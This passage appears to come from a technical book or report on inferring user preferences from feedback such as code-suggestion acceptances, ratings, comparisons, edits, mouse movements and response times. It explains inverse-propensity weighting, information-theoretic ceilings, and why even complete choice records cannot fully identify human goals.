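The researchers could count these mistakes only because Copilot had shown users every logged suggestion. Once such a filter is running, the logs contain nothing about the suggestions it hides. GitHub has since added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot.

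Al Awad and colleagues' filter, which held back 35% of requests in daily use, leaves the same gap in the record. On data from before its launch, it would have blocked only 3.5% of the suggestions that programmers accepted. Nobody can calculate that figure for the period after the launch from the log alone, because programmers never saw the suggestions that the filter blocked.

The log shows that the filter can't account for the whole rise in the acceptance rate, from 18.4% to 34.2%. Even if the filter had blocked only suggestions that programmers would have rejected, the rate would have reached only about 28% if nothing else had changed. Something else must also have raised it, perhaps growing familiarity with the tool.

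This kind of filter could also reinforce its own predictions. The most influential input to Al Awad and colleagues' filter was the programmer's recent record of acceptances. After a run of rejections, the filter is more likely to withhold suggestions, so the programmer has fewer chances to accept one and improve the record.

Showing the suggestions most likely to be accepted leaves a further gap in the record. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had a model trained on Copilot logs rank the fragments. When the first few lines were in place, the top-ranked fragment often came from the start of what remained. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. A programmer is more likely to accept one correct word than seven correct lines because there is less to disagree with. A tool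 that ranked suggestions this way would seldom show a full solution, so it would collect little evidence of how much programmers value full solutions.

### Weighting by propensity

If developers know the propensities, they can correct for some of this. *Inverse-propensity weighting* makes each recorded act stand for the similar cases that left no record:

estimated share liked = (1/N) × (the sum of Y/e over all N answers)

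Here *e* is the propensity for each answer. Suppose users like 60 of 100 factual answers and 60 of 100 conversational ones, and the propensities are 0.5 and 0.05 respectively. Users will copy 30 of the factual answers and 3 of the conversational ones, so the factual answers look ten times better. Dividing by the propensities gives the correct count for both types: 30/0.5 = 60 and 3/0.05 = 60.

The correction is sensitive to small changes when propensities are small. If the developer guesses 0.1 for conversation when the true value is 0.05, the estimate drops from 60 to 30. Even with the right propensity, one extra copy raises the estimate from 60 to 80.

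The formula also fails if people are more likely to act on answers they like. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, users always acted on answers they liked and acted half the time on the others. If they like 60 answers out of 100, there are 60 copies and the average propensity is 0.8, so the formula gives 60/0.8 = 75 liked answers instead of 60. In the experiments, a reward model trained with inverse-propensity weighting did worse on HelpSteer than one that counted silence as dislike, with an R² of 0.06 against 0.12. Wang and colleagues say such methods do poorly because they still treat uncopied answers as disliked.

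For hidden suggestions, a developer doesn't have to guess the probability of display, because the tool controls what is shown. If it shows a random 5% of the suggestions it would normally hold back, that probability is 0.05, and each acceptance among them counts as 20. A filter with a fixed threshold never shows anything below it, so the probability is zero. The formula would then have to divide by zero, and no reweighting of the log can recover what programmers would have done with those suggestions.

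## How much one acceptance says compared with ratings, comparisons and edits

Even when a developer interprets an acceptance correctly, it narrows down what the person wants only a little. Information theory measures how much, in *bits*. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If a system gives each hypothesis about a person's preferences a probability *p*, its uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

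H = −(the sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all the hypotheses)

The *mutual information* between a signal and a preference is the average fall in this uncertainty when the signal arrives:

I = H(before the signal) − average H(after the signal)

The calculation gives the same number the other way round, as the average fall in uncertainty about the signal when someone learns the preference. A signal therefore can't carry more information than there was uncertainty about the signal beforehand. This sets a ceiling for each type of feedback:

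| Feedback | Ceiling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1 bit | Pressing Tab or typing something else |
| Picking one of K outputs | log₂ K | 2 bits for four outputs |
| Rating with L levels | log₂ L | 2.3 bits for five stars |
| Edit or written correction | log₂ of the number of texts the person could have written | About 133 bits for ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 |

Real feedback usually carries much less information than it could. It reaches the maximum only if every response is equally likely in advance and the person's preference alone determines the response. The students in Hutchison and colleagues' programming course accepted about 25% of suggestions on the strict count, which lowers the maximum for an accept-or-reject response from 1 bit to 0.81. Habits lower it further. Jiang and colleagues' network predicted acceptance with 92% accuracy, on balanced data, before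 the suggestion appeared. If a system already has the information the network used, the response can add at most 0.40 bits on average about anything else, including the code.

An acceptance that was certain in advance carries no information, however much the user liked the output. Most of the 133 bits in a ten-word correction concern grammar and the facts of the job, so that figure greatly overstates what a developer could learn about preferences from the edit.

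### The route planner in bits

The haulage company's route planner proposes a cheap plan with night driving. It assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the user cares only about cost and that the user dislikes night work. That is one bit of uncertainty, so no type of feedback could give the planner more than one bit about which is true.

The first kind of user accepts the plan with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.27. After an acceptance, the probability that the user dislikes night work is 0.23, which leaves 0.78 bits of uncertainty. After a rejection, that probability is 0.86, which leaves 0.58 bits. The planner's predicted acceptance rate is 57%, so an average of 0.70 bits rem ​ain, and the mutual information is 0.30 bits.

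In this example, an acceptance provides about 0.22 bits and a rejection about 0.42, because the second kind of user is six times as likely as the first to reject the plan, while the first is only about three times as likely as the second to accept it. Two independent responses to plans of this kind would provide 0.49 bits in total, less than twice the average of 0.30 bits from one response, because the second response partly repeats the first.

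The planner could also ask something else. Suppose it has a daytime plan that is worth 0 to the user who cares only about cost and 1 to the user who dislikes night work. The noisy choice model then gives these results:

| What the planner offers | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject the night plan | 0.30 bits |
| Accept or reject the day plan | 0.04 bits |
| Choose between the night plan and the day plan | 0.47 bits |
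| Choose the night plan, the day plan or neither | 0.41 bits |
| Accept or reject a plan worth 5 to the first user and 4 to the second | 0.002 bits |

So the amount of information gained depends on which options the planner offers as well as on the type of feedback. The comparison gives the most information because the two kinds of user tend to choose opposite plans. The first picks the night plan with probability 0.88, and the second picks it with probability 0.12. But if the planner offered two night plans that differed only in price, and both kinds of user cared equally about the saving, the choice would give no information about how the user feels about night work.

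In the last row, the system offers only things that people like. The two users' values differ by one unit, as they do for the day plan, but both accept almost every time, so the planner learns about a twentieth as much. A system that always shows the option most likely to be accepted will tend to get similarly uninformative responses.

Adding "neither" to the comparison raises the most information an answer can give from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, but lowers the information actually gained, because some users of both kinds now pick "neither", which doesn't distinguish them well. However, it also lets the planner find out that neither plan is worth having.

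### Demonstrations and other kinds of feedback

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to let a robot choose what feedback to request. The robot had to learn how much a simulated person valued the coloured cells of a grid. It could ask the person to demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop the robot partway along a route.

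In a demonstration, the person picks from every possible route. Demonstrations gave the most information of the three when the simulated person chose consistently, with a high value of the rationality parameter β. When the person was erratic, a comparison gave more, even with the same β for both. An erratic demonstrator often takes a route that would be about equally likely whatever they wanted. A comparison offers only two routes, and the robot can choose two that help it distinguish between its hypotheses about what the person wants.

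β also matters a great deal within a single type of feedback. For the route planner, the yield of accept or reject falls from 0.30 bits to 0.09 if β is 0.5 instead of 1, and rises to 0.85 if β is 3.

Ghosal and colleagues compared the most informative question of each type, without accounting for the time and effort each type requires from the person. Their result therefore applies to well-chosen questions, and a comparison picked at random could easily do much worse. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) treats the small amount of information in each comparison as a serious limitation, because a comparison gives a robot one answer, while a demonstration shows it an action at every step. Bıyık addresses this by choosing comparisons for the information they are expected to give.

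Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six types in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving:

- a rating from 1 to 10
- a comparison between two stretches of behaviour
- a demonstration
- a correction to an existing stretch of behaviour
- a description, which gives a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions
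- a comparison between two such groups

The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback, then used it to train an agent. Other types often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two descriptive types generally did best, although demonstrations did better in an environment with a swimming robot. The descriptive types were also less affected by errors the researchers added to the feedback.

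The experiment shows that comparisons aren't inherently the best way to learn a reward, at least if people can supply the alternatives accurately. But it doesn't show that developers should collect descriptions, because Metz and colleagues generated all the feedback from the true reward or from trained expert agents. Their descriptions gave the average true reward of a group of situations, which few people could supply. They also used about 10,000 items of each type of feedback, although a person can compare two clips much faster than they can demonstrate a skill.

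### Ratings and graded answers

Choosing between "strongly prefer A", "slightly prefer A", "slightly prefer B" and "strongly prefer B" conveys at most 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a plain "A" or "B". But Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that the plain choice can give a more accurate ranking. They rank items by total points. The binary version gives one point for each win, while the graded version gives more points for a strong preference than a slight one. With enough comparisons, the binary version makes fewer mistakes.

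The proof depends on how Xu and colleagues assume people use the scale. In their model, the difference in quality between two items affects which one a person prefers but, given that choice, not how strongly they say they prefer it. Someone is then as likely to say "strongly" about two nearly equal films as about a great film and a terrible one. The stated strength gives no further information about the items, so summing the strengths only adds noise. If people do say "strongly" more often when the difference is large, the proof doesn't apply.

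Xu and colleagues also tested binary and graded comparisons on real film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens, using the difference between a user's ratings of two films as the graded comparison. They used 70% of these comparisons to estimate which film people preferred, then tried to predict the rest. Binary comparisons again did better. But the test checked only whether each prediction picked the preferred film, not by how much it was preferred, which favours binary comparisons.

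Another problem with ratings is that people apply different standards. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) isolates this problem with a model in which all users agree on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes. Each user gives a thumbs-up to every item above a personal threshold. The first user's ratings sort the items into two groups, and each later user can split at most one group. To tell two neighbouring items apart, the system needs a user whose threshold lies between them, but it can't know anyone's threshold before asking for ratings.

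Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking of *n* items takes on the order of *n*² users, each giving at least one rating. A sorting algorithm needs only about *n* log *n* comparisons. For 100 items, that is roughly 10,000 users against 660 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. A five-star scale would cut the number of users to about a quarter, since each user then has four thresholds. The gap is also much smaller if each item only has to be within a few places of its true position, because the number of users then only has to grow in proportion to *n*.

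Accepting or rejecting an output works like a thumbs-up with an unknown threshold, because the outside option sets the standard the output has to meet. A programmer with a fixed threshold who never made a mistake could accept a thousand lines without revealing which of any two was better. Inconsistency helps because people in the noisy choice model accept better outputs more often, so acceptance rates over many similar offers reveal differences in quality.

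### Mixing ratings with comparisons

A developer can combine types of feedback. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) simulated a user with a fixed amount of effort to divide between rating and comparing 100 items. When a rating and a comparison took equal effort and the system chose items at random, mixing them brought no benefit, and comparisons alone did slightly better.

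The result changed when the researchers made comparisons three or eight times as expensive as ratings, gave much more weight to errors about the best items, used early ratings to decide which items to compare, and assumed that a few items were far better than the rest. A mixture of ratings and comparisons then did best. In one simulation, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 with either type alone and above 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each type at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

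Low-effort ratings can quickly separate good items from bad ones, but they are less useful for ordering the good ones. Comparisons can order the good items, but a system that spends them on pairs of bad items wastes most of the effort. Fageot and colleagues assume that all ratings share one threshold, which the system learns as it goes. Their simulated ratings therefore avoid the drawback that Villemaud and colleagues identified, and real ratings from many different users would probably be less informative.

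Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study the related problem of choosing the best few candidates, such as job applicants or language models, from a large pool with a limited number of evaluations. After each answer, their algorithm selects which items to evaluate next and whether to have them rated or compared. It tends to use ratings early and comparisons later. Like Fageot and colleagues, they use a common threshold, and they treat differences between evaluators as noise.

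Goldberger and Rudi found that an obvious strategy, choosing the evaluation most likely to improve the final selection immediately, can get stuck. A single yes-or-no answer carries limited information, which limits how much it can change the estimates. If no single answer could change the current selection, the strategy gives every question a value of zero, even when several answers together could change it. Their algorithm instead values an answer by how much it reduces uncertainty about candidates near the cut-off, and switches to the obvious strategy for the last few questions. In simulations, it beat the existing methods.

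Counting all information equally also causes a problem. Unlike comparisons, ratings give information about the average quality of the pool. That average doesn't help identify the best candidates, so a system that rewards any fall in uncertainty will request too many ratings. Acceptances may have a similar problem, since much of the information they provide may be about how often a person accepts things in general, which doesn't help a developer decide which of two outputs is better.

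### Edits

An edit can reveal not only that something was wrong with an output but also what it was. Suppose the user of the route planner changes the departure time from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. and leaves the toll road in the plan. The new time makes it almost certain that the user objects to night work. Keeping the toll road suggests that it was acceptable, which the planner couldn't have learned from a rejection.

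*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) turned this idea into a task called PRELUDE. An assistant drafts summaries or emails, a user edits them, and the assistant tries to reduce the amount of editing over time. The study's method, CIPHER, has a language model read each edit and describe the preference behind it in words, such as a liking for bullet points. When the assistant gets a new document, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents and adds a summary of them to the prompt. With GPT-4 playing the user, CIPHER led to less editing than the alternatives in the study. A real user could also read the descriptions and correct them.

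Misra and colleagues' three approaches differ in how much of an edit they use. Imitation uses every word of the edited text, while measuring the amount of editing reduces the edit to one number. Training the model to prefer the edited text treats the edit as a choice between the old text and the new one, and ignores the many other texts the user could have written. Metz and colleagues treated their corrections the same way, as comparisons in which the corrected behaviour beats the original. Scored this way, a carefully rewritten paragraph gives the model little more information than a stated preference for the rewrite would.

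### Mouse movements, gaze and response time

Signals that people give off without meaning to are at the other extreme. In Chang and colleagues' study, whose dataset is called IFLLM, 59 workers asked 1,336 questions about topics from Wikipedia. In about half the tasks, they saw answers from two language models side by side and said which they preferred. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used each worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking on the screen.

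Adding mouse and gaze data to the text raised a model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer from about 55% to 64%. Part of this gain is doubtful because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the answers they later tested on. Accuracy was 61% when the model used every measurement.

If a worker is equally likely to choose either answer, a prediction that is right 64% of the time gives about 0.06 bits of information about the choice, and one that is right 61% of the time gives about 0.04. Asking the worker directly gives one full bit.

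Most of the useful measurements tracked reading time and progress through the answer, since workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data helped more than gaze data overall, especially for long answers, because people have to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. Gaze data mattered more for short answers, where the mouse often stays still.

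Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had a larger model score the results from 1 to 10. Predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text alone and 0.11 for the workers' own stated choices. The predictions probably worked better than the stated choices because they came with a level of confidence, so training could concentrate on the clearest cases. The stated choices went through a different training method that gave them all equal weight. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than a stated choice. A reward model that uses mouse data also can't score an answer until somebody has read it.

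The time a person takes to decide can provide information that the decision doesn't. Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the *drift–diffusion model*. Evidence builds up noisily in the person's mind, drifting towards the better option, until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. The drift is faster when the difference in value is larger. With a drift of *v* and boundaries at a distance *a* on either side of the starting point, and the noise scaled to 1, the model gives

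P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

The first formula is the noisy choice model for two options. The second gives the average decision time, which adds information when a choice is easy. With *a* set to 1, doubling *v* from 2 to 4 raises the chance of picking the better option only from 98.2% to 99.97%, a difference a developer would need a great many choices to notice. The average decision time roughly halves, from 0.48 to 0.25. Response time can therefore reveal how strong a preference is when the choice itself carries almost no information because it was nearly certain in advance.

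Response time is harder to use outside a laboratory. It includes reading time, which depends on the output's length. A slow response can mean the options were close, but the workers in Chang and colleagues' study also spent longer on answers they liked. A very fast Tab press could mean the suggestion was obviously right, or that the programmer had put off reading it. Developers would at least have to allow for length and the user's usual speed before they could learn much from response time.

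### Many weak signals or a few strong ones

Few users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a company may have dozens of implicit signals for every explicit one. Averaging many weak signals reduces random errors, but not errors that tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose a company estimates what share of users prefer its new model, using *N* independent yes-or-no signals that are wrong by a fixed amount on average. The typical error of the estimate is at most about

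√(bias² + 0.25/*N*)

Suppose the new model writes lists that are easy to paste, so copying overstates its popularity by five percentage points. With 100,000 copying signals, the random part of the error is only 0.16 points, but the total error is still about 5 points. If 2% of those users also gave an unbiased rating, the company would have 2,000 ratings with an error of about 1.1 points. Any more than 100 unbiased ratings would give a smaller error than any amount of copying data.

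The ratings may be biased too, though. People who click thumbs-down are probably more annoyed than most, so a company that relies on ratings could end up with a larger error than if it had used the copying data. Some biases also cancel out when comparing two models. If copying overstates the popularity of the old and new models by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. This fails when the models write different kinds of answers and users are more inclined to copy one kind than the other.

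Adjusting β doesn't remove this kind of error either. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, such as giving too little weight to the future or expecting good outcomes too often. They then estimated β from feedback on tasks where the robot was given the person's goal. This helped with short-sighted people but not with optimistic ones, and the robot often did much worse than one given the exact bias. A lower β gives each choice less weight, but it doesn't correct for the direction in which the choices are wrong. If β has to be guessed, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. As the assumed β rises, the probability of a mistaken choice under the person's true preferences shrinks exponentially, so a system that assumes too high a β can rule out those preferences after a few mistakes.

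A small amount of explicit feedback can be most useful for interpreting implicit feedback. Chang and colleagues could work out what mouse movements meant only because the same workers had also said which answer they preferred. A company could ask a random sample of users what they thought of an answer, then compare their replies with what they copied to estimate how misleading the copying data are. It would need to ask again whenever the interface or the style of the answers changed, since either could change what people copy without changing what they like.

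## Whether a complete record of choices would identify human goals

More data would solve many of the problems described so far, but even a perfect record of choices might not show a company what its users want. In such a record, every user would have judged every possible output as many times as needed, with no logging errors or missing responses. Statisticians treat this as a question of *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. If the data would only narrow the possibilities to a group, the answer is *partially identifiable*.

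### Acceptance rates and rewards

In the noisy choice model, the log-odds of acceptance depend on how much better the output is than the outside option:

log(P(accept) / P(reject)) = β × (reward of the output − reward of the outside option)

With unlimited data, a developer would know the log-odds of acceptance exactly. Suppose the user of the haulage company's route planner accepts a night plan 88% of the time and a day plan 73% of the time, so the log-odds are about 2 and 1. If β is 1, the night plan is worth 2 units more than going without a plan, and the day plan is worth 1 unit more. If β is 0.5, they are worth 4 and 2 units more. Because β and the rewards appear only as a product, the same record fits a user who cares a lot but chooses erratically and one who cares less but chooses consistently. The developer still learns that the night plan's advantage is twice the day plan's, so the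 record fixes the rewards up to scale. That is enough to choose between plans for this user, but not to weigh this user's wishes against another user's, since the two may have different values of β.

The outside option is a bigger problem. When the developer subtracts one plan's log-odds from another's in the same situation, the outside option cancels out because both plans compete with it, but it doesn't cancel between situations. If the user accepts 88% of plans for deliveries to Leeds but only 50% for Hull, the Hull plans may be worse, or they may be just as good and the company may have a driver who knows the way to Hull and manages well without a plan. Adding the same amount to the value of the Hull plans and of the Hull outside option leaves every acceptance rate unchanged. A developer who ranked destinations by acceptance rate could easily spend months improving the plans that were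 already the best.

### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to describe gaps like these. It treats a data source as a function that takes a person's true rewards and returns the data those rewards would produce. If two sets of rewards produce the same data, no amount of that data can tell them apart. The *invariance partition* of a data source groups together all the sets of rewards that produce the same data. The source's *ambiguity* is what the data leaves undetermined within each group.

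A use of the rewards, such as picking the best plan, also has a partition, which groups together the sets of rewards that lead to the same result. This partition is the use's *ambiguity tolerance*. A data source is sufficient for a use if all the sets of rewards it can't tell apart give the same result in that use. A complete record for Hull is sufficient for choosing among Hull plans, because adding the same amount to all their rewards doesn't change which plan is best. It isn't sufficient for deciding whether to improve the Hull plans or the Leeds plans.

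Skalse and colleagues' theorem on comparisons assumes that people follow the noisy choice model with a known β. If people compare every possible pair of fragments of behaviour, down to single steps, unlimited data determine the reward of every step that can happen. If they compare only complete trajectories from the start, the data don't determine the reward of steps that nobody can reach. The data also can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by *potential shaping*, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing how much better one trajectory is than another.

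A record of accepted and rejected outputs is more like the second case, since people usually judge a finished plan or function. If every delivery route that arrives at the depot also leaves it, choices among whole routes can't show how much of the value comes from arriving and how much from leaving. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the planner only has to pick routes.

The theorem also requires comparisons between all the trajectories, but accepting an output only shows how it compares with the outside option. The developer can still compare any two outputs for the same request by subtracting their log-odds of acceptance. The record provides no comparison between outputs for different requests unless the outside option is worth the same in both.

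Comparisons, like acceptance rates, show how much more users value one plan than another only because people make mistakes. Users who never made mistakes would reveal only how they rank the plans. Skalse and colleagues point out that the errors in the noisy choice model reveal the size of the difference, but many other kinds of error do not.

A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but not between risky ones. For example, a user might like the night plan best, then the day plan, then no plan. If the night plan is worth 2 and no plan is worth 0, a 50% chance of each is worth 1 on average. The ranking is the same whether the day plan is worth 0.5 or 1.5, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the user would prefer a guaranteed day plan to that gamble.

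### When nobody knows how well people choose

All of this assumes that people are more likely to choose what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could learn without that assumption. It explains a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, which covers everything that turns the rewards into actions, including skill, habits and biases. The observer has to work out both from the behaviour alone.

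Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner (a rule for turning rewards into actions) that ignores the rewards and produces whatever the person did. Watching for longer doesn't help, since this is true even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The obvious objection is that such a planner is a cheat, and that a sensible observer would look for a simpler explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the cheats are among the simplest explanations available. They describe three, which look like this for a programmer who accepts every suggestion:

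- The programmer values nothing, and accepts suggestions regardless.
- The programmer values accepting suggestions for its own sake, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The programmer hates accepting suggestions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these predicts the programmer's behaviour perfectly without referring to working code, a deadline or trust in the tool, though at least one of those presumably affects the behaviour.

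Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must be able to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three explanations above are that program plus a line or two. A sensible explanation needs more, because it has to separate what people want from their mistakes. For example, a full account would have to include anchoring, a mistake in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the reverse and plans badly enough to get the same result.

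Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable programming language, the degenerate explanations are close to the shortest possible, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is much longer. Their evidence for the conjecture is mostly that people disagree with each other, and with their own earlier views, about what counts as rational.

The log-odds formula has a small version of the same problem. If β could be negative, people would tend to choose what they valued least, and the same record would fit equally well if β and every difference in reward changed sign. Developers ignore this possibility, and they are surely right to, but they could not rule it out from any record of choices.

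### Why inference is still possible

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, called *normative assumptions*. They hope that a few minimal ones would let a system learn the rest from data. In the programmer's case, it might be enough to assume that people want something beyond the act of pressing a key, and that they do better than chance at getting it. These assumptions rule out all three degenerate explanations, but we still couldn't tell whether the programmer trusts the tool or is just in a hurry.

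Learning the planner from data is hard even with some assumptions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2019 study that learned the planner and the rewards in two separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each can separate some rewards that the other can't. But most of the sources they studied have similar gaps within one environment, so they suggest gathering data from several environments. For the route planner, recording what the user did after each rejection would probably help more than another thousand rejections, because it would provide evidence about the outside option.

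Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies if the developer only adds new evidence. The programmer could say, "I accept everything because I check it all later." But this statement is also behaviour, and a planner that produces false statements fits it as well as one that produces true ones. The developer has to make the fairly modest assumption that people usually tell the truth about such things.

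A system that only predicts choices needs no assumption of this kind. For example, a tool that predicts whether the programmer will accept the next suggestion can use any of the three explanations, since they all make the same prediction. But they differ on what would be good for the programmer. If accepting is valuable in itself, the tool should offer as many suggestions as possible. If the programmer hates accepting, the tool should offer none, and if the programmer values nothing, the number of suggestions makes no difference. A system therefore needs such an assumption once it acts on what it infers people want.

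### Options that people never noticed

Economists study a less extreme problem, in which people choose sensibly but only from the options they noticed, called their *consideration set*. Charles Manski pointed out in 1977 that the usual methods require the analyst to know who chose, what they chose and what they could have chosen, but that surveys often leave out what they could have chosen (quoted in Azrieli and Rehbeck, *Marginal stochastic choice*, 2025). A chatbot log has a similar gap if it shows that a user copied the first of five answers but not whether the user scrolled down to the others.

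According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019), a person's choice shows that they preferred it to all the other options if they considered every one, but shows nothing about their preferences if they considered only one. Between these extremes, knowing the minimum number of options they considered gives partial information about their preferences. A user who considered at least three of the five answers must have picked one of their own top three, because they can have missed at most two better answers.

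Barseghyan and colleagues applied this reasoning to households' choices of car insurance deductibles. For more than three in four households, the model could explain the choices only if the household had considered just some of the deductibles. Once the model allowed for this, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data.

Choices sometimes also contain evidence about attention. In *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) study people who already have a default, such as last year's insurance plan. If everyone compares all the plans, raising the default's price by $100 should cause as much switching as cutting every rival's price by $100. If many people look around only when their own plan gets worse, the price rise will cause more switching than the cuts. The difference between the two responses shows how many more people the rise prompted to look.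 To find out how many were already looking, the analyst also has to assume that everyone would look if the default became bad enough.

In a laboratory experiment where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods, the method accurately recovered how often each good had been available from the choices alone. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied it to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, where more than 90% of people keep their existing plan. They estimated that automatically moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring almost no benefit on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits. A model that assumed full attention would have predicted no effect from either policy, because people would opt out.

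These results depend on restrictions that may not hold elsewhere. For example, the hidden influences on attention have to be unrelated to the hidden influences on preference, which is doubtful for programmers who ignore a tool because they dislike it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl accept that choices alone can't identify preferences if consideration can vary in any way at all. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) adds another difficulty by showing that responses to prices can be asymmetric even when everyone considers every option, if people's choices also depend on their income.

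Bhattacharya and Martin also show that an analyst can answer some questions about welfare without separating preference from attention. Suppose the price of a coding assistant rises by $10 a month, and the analyst wants to know how much money would make each customer as well off as before. A customer needs more than $4 if they would still buy the assistant at a price $4 higher, given $4 more income. The share of people who need more than $4 is therefore the share who would buy it on those terms, which the analyst can estimate from demand at different prices and incomes. People who have never heard of the assistant don't buy it and don't need compensation, so the calculation is correct for them even if the analyst doesn't know why they didn't buy.

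The general proof covers any number of products, provided that the price change doesn't affect which ones people consider. Under that condition, Bhattacharya and Martin prove that a market in which people overlook some products can look exactly like one in which they notice those products and dislike them, and the compensation is the same in both. But advertising an overlooked product would be useful in the first market and pointless in the second, so deciding whether to advertise requires knowing which market it is. If price rises make people stop considering some products, the data give only upper and lower bounds on the share of people whom a given sum would compensate. A few people could then suffer very large losses that demand doesn't reveal.

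### When the system chooses the options

AI systems often select what to show based on what they have learned about the user, which makes even a full record of the displayed options misleading. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food delivery app. Half of its users prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The app adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Among users who see the expensive restaurant, 90% order from the original sushi restaurant, compared with 10% of users who don't see it. The new restaurant seems to push people towards the original one, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

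Wang proves that any pattern of choices could come from perfectly consistent users if the system matches the options to their tastes. The analyst can still use how often each set of options appeared to put bounds on the share of users who would choose a given option. In the example, between 45% and 50% of all users would choose the ordinary sushi restaurant if everyone saw the longer list. An app could measure this share directly by showing the longer list to a random sample of users.

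### Pooled choices that describe nobody

Many companies fit a single reward model to the combined choices of different users. When users split evenly between answers A and B, there are at least three possible explanations, according to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026). Everyone may be close to indifferent and choosing at random. Users may form two camps with firm and opposite views. Or they may have wanted to answer "neither" or "it depends", but the interface made them pick one.

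More anonymous choices can't show whether a split comes from noise, from camps that disagree, or from people who have no answer. Asking the same people again reveals camps, because members of a camp repeat their answer while people who choose at random change it half the time. Adding an option to abstain reveals who has no answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both methods to tell all three cases apart. The right response is to average out noise, personalise the answers for camps, and ask a better question when people have no answer.

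A single reward model can also get the average preference wrong. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers by 1 unit and 30% prefer long ones by 4 units. On average, long answers are worth 0.5 units more. But with β at 1, the short answer wins about 51.7% of comparisons, so a reward model would score it about 0.07 units higher than the long one. That small difference describes a nearly indifferent user, and no such user exists.

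*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that a model trained on pooled comparisons learns to rank options by *Borda count*, which is how often each option beats the alternatives, regardless of how strongly people prefer it. No method can recover the average reward from anonymous choices alone.

Response times can supply the missing information if people decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift–diffusion model to prove that choices and response times together identify the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. In tests on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later rewards, estimates that used response times kept improving with more data, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at a fixed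 error. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If users who prefer long answers decide faster because they need less evidence than others, the method will overstate how much they care.

A developer might instead try to work out how many users of each type there are. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) shows that when users all choose from one set of options, this is possible only if each type can be paired with a different option that it might choose. There must therefore be at least as many options as types, so a choice between only "accept" and "reject" can't reveal the mix of three or more types, however many people make it.

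### Why the engineer wants a bridge

Choices within a technical domain don't reveal much of what people want from the work. Suppose an engineer chooses among bridge designs that an AI system proposes. The reward of each design is *V* + *c*, where *V* is the value of having a crossing at all and *c* covers differences between designs, such as cost and ease of maintenance. *V* cancels out when the engineer compares two designs. It also cancels out if the alternative to accepting any of them is a bridge by another design office. Even a complete record of the engineer's choices would therefore fit any value of *V* and any reason for wanting the bridge.

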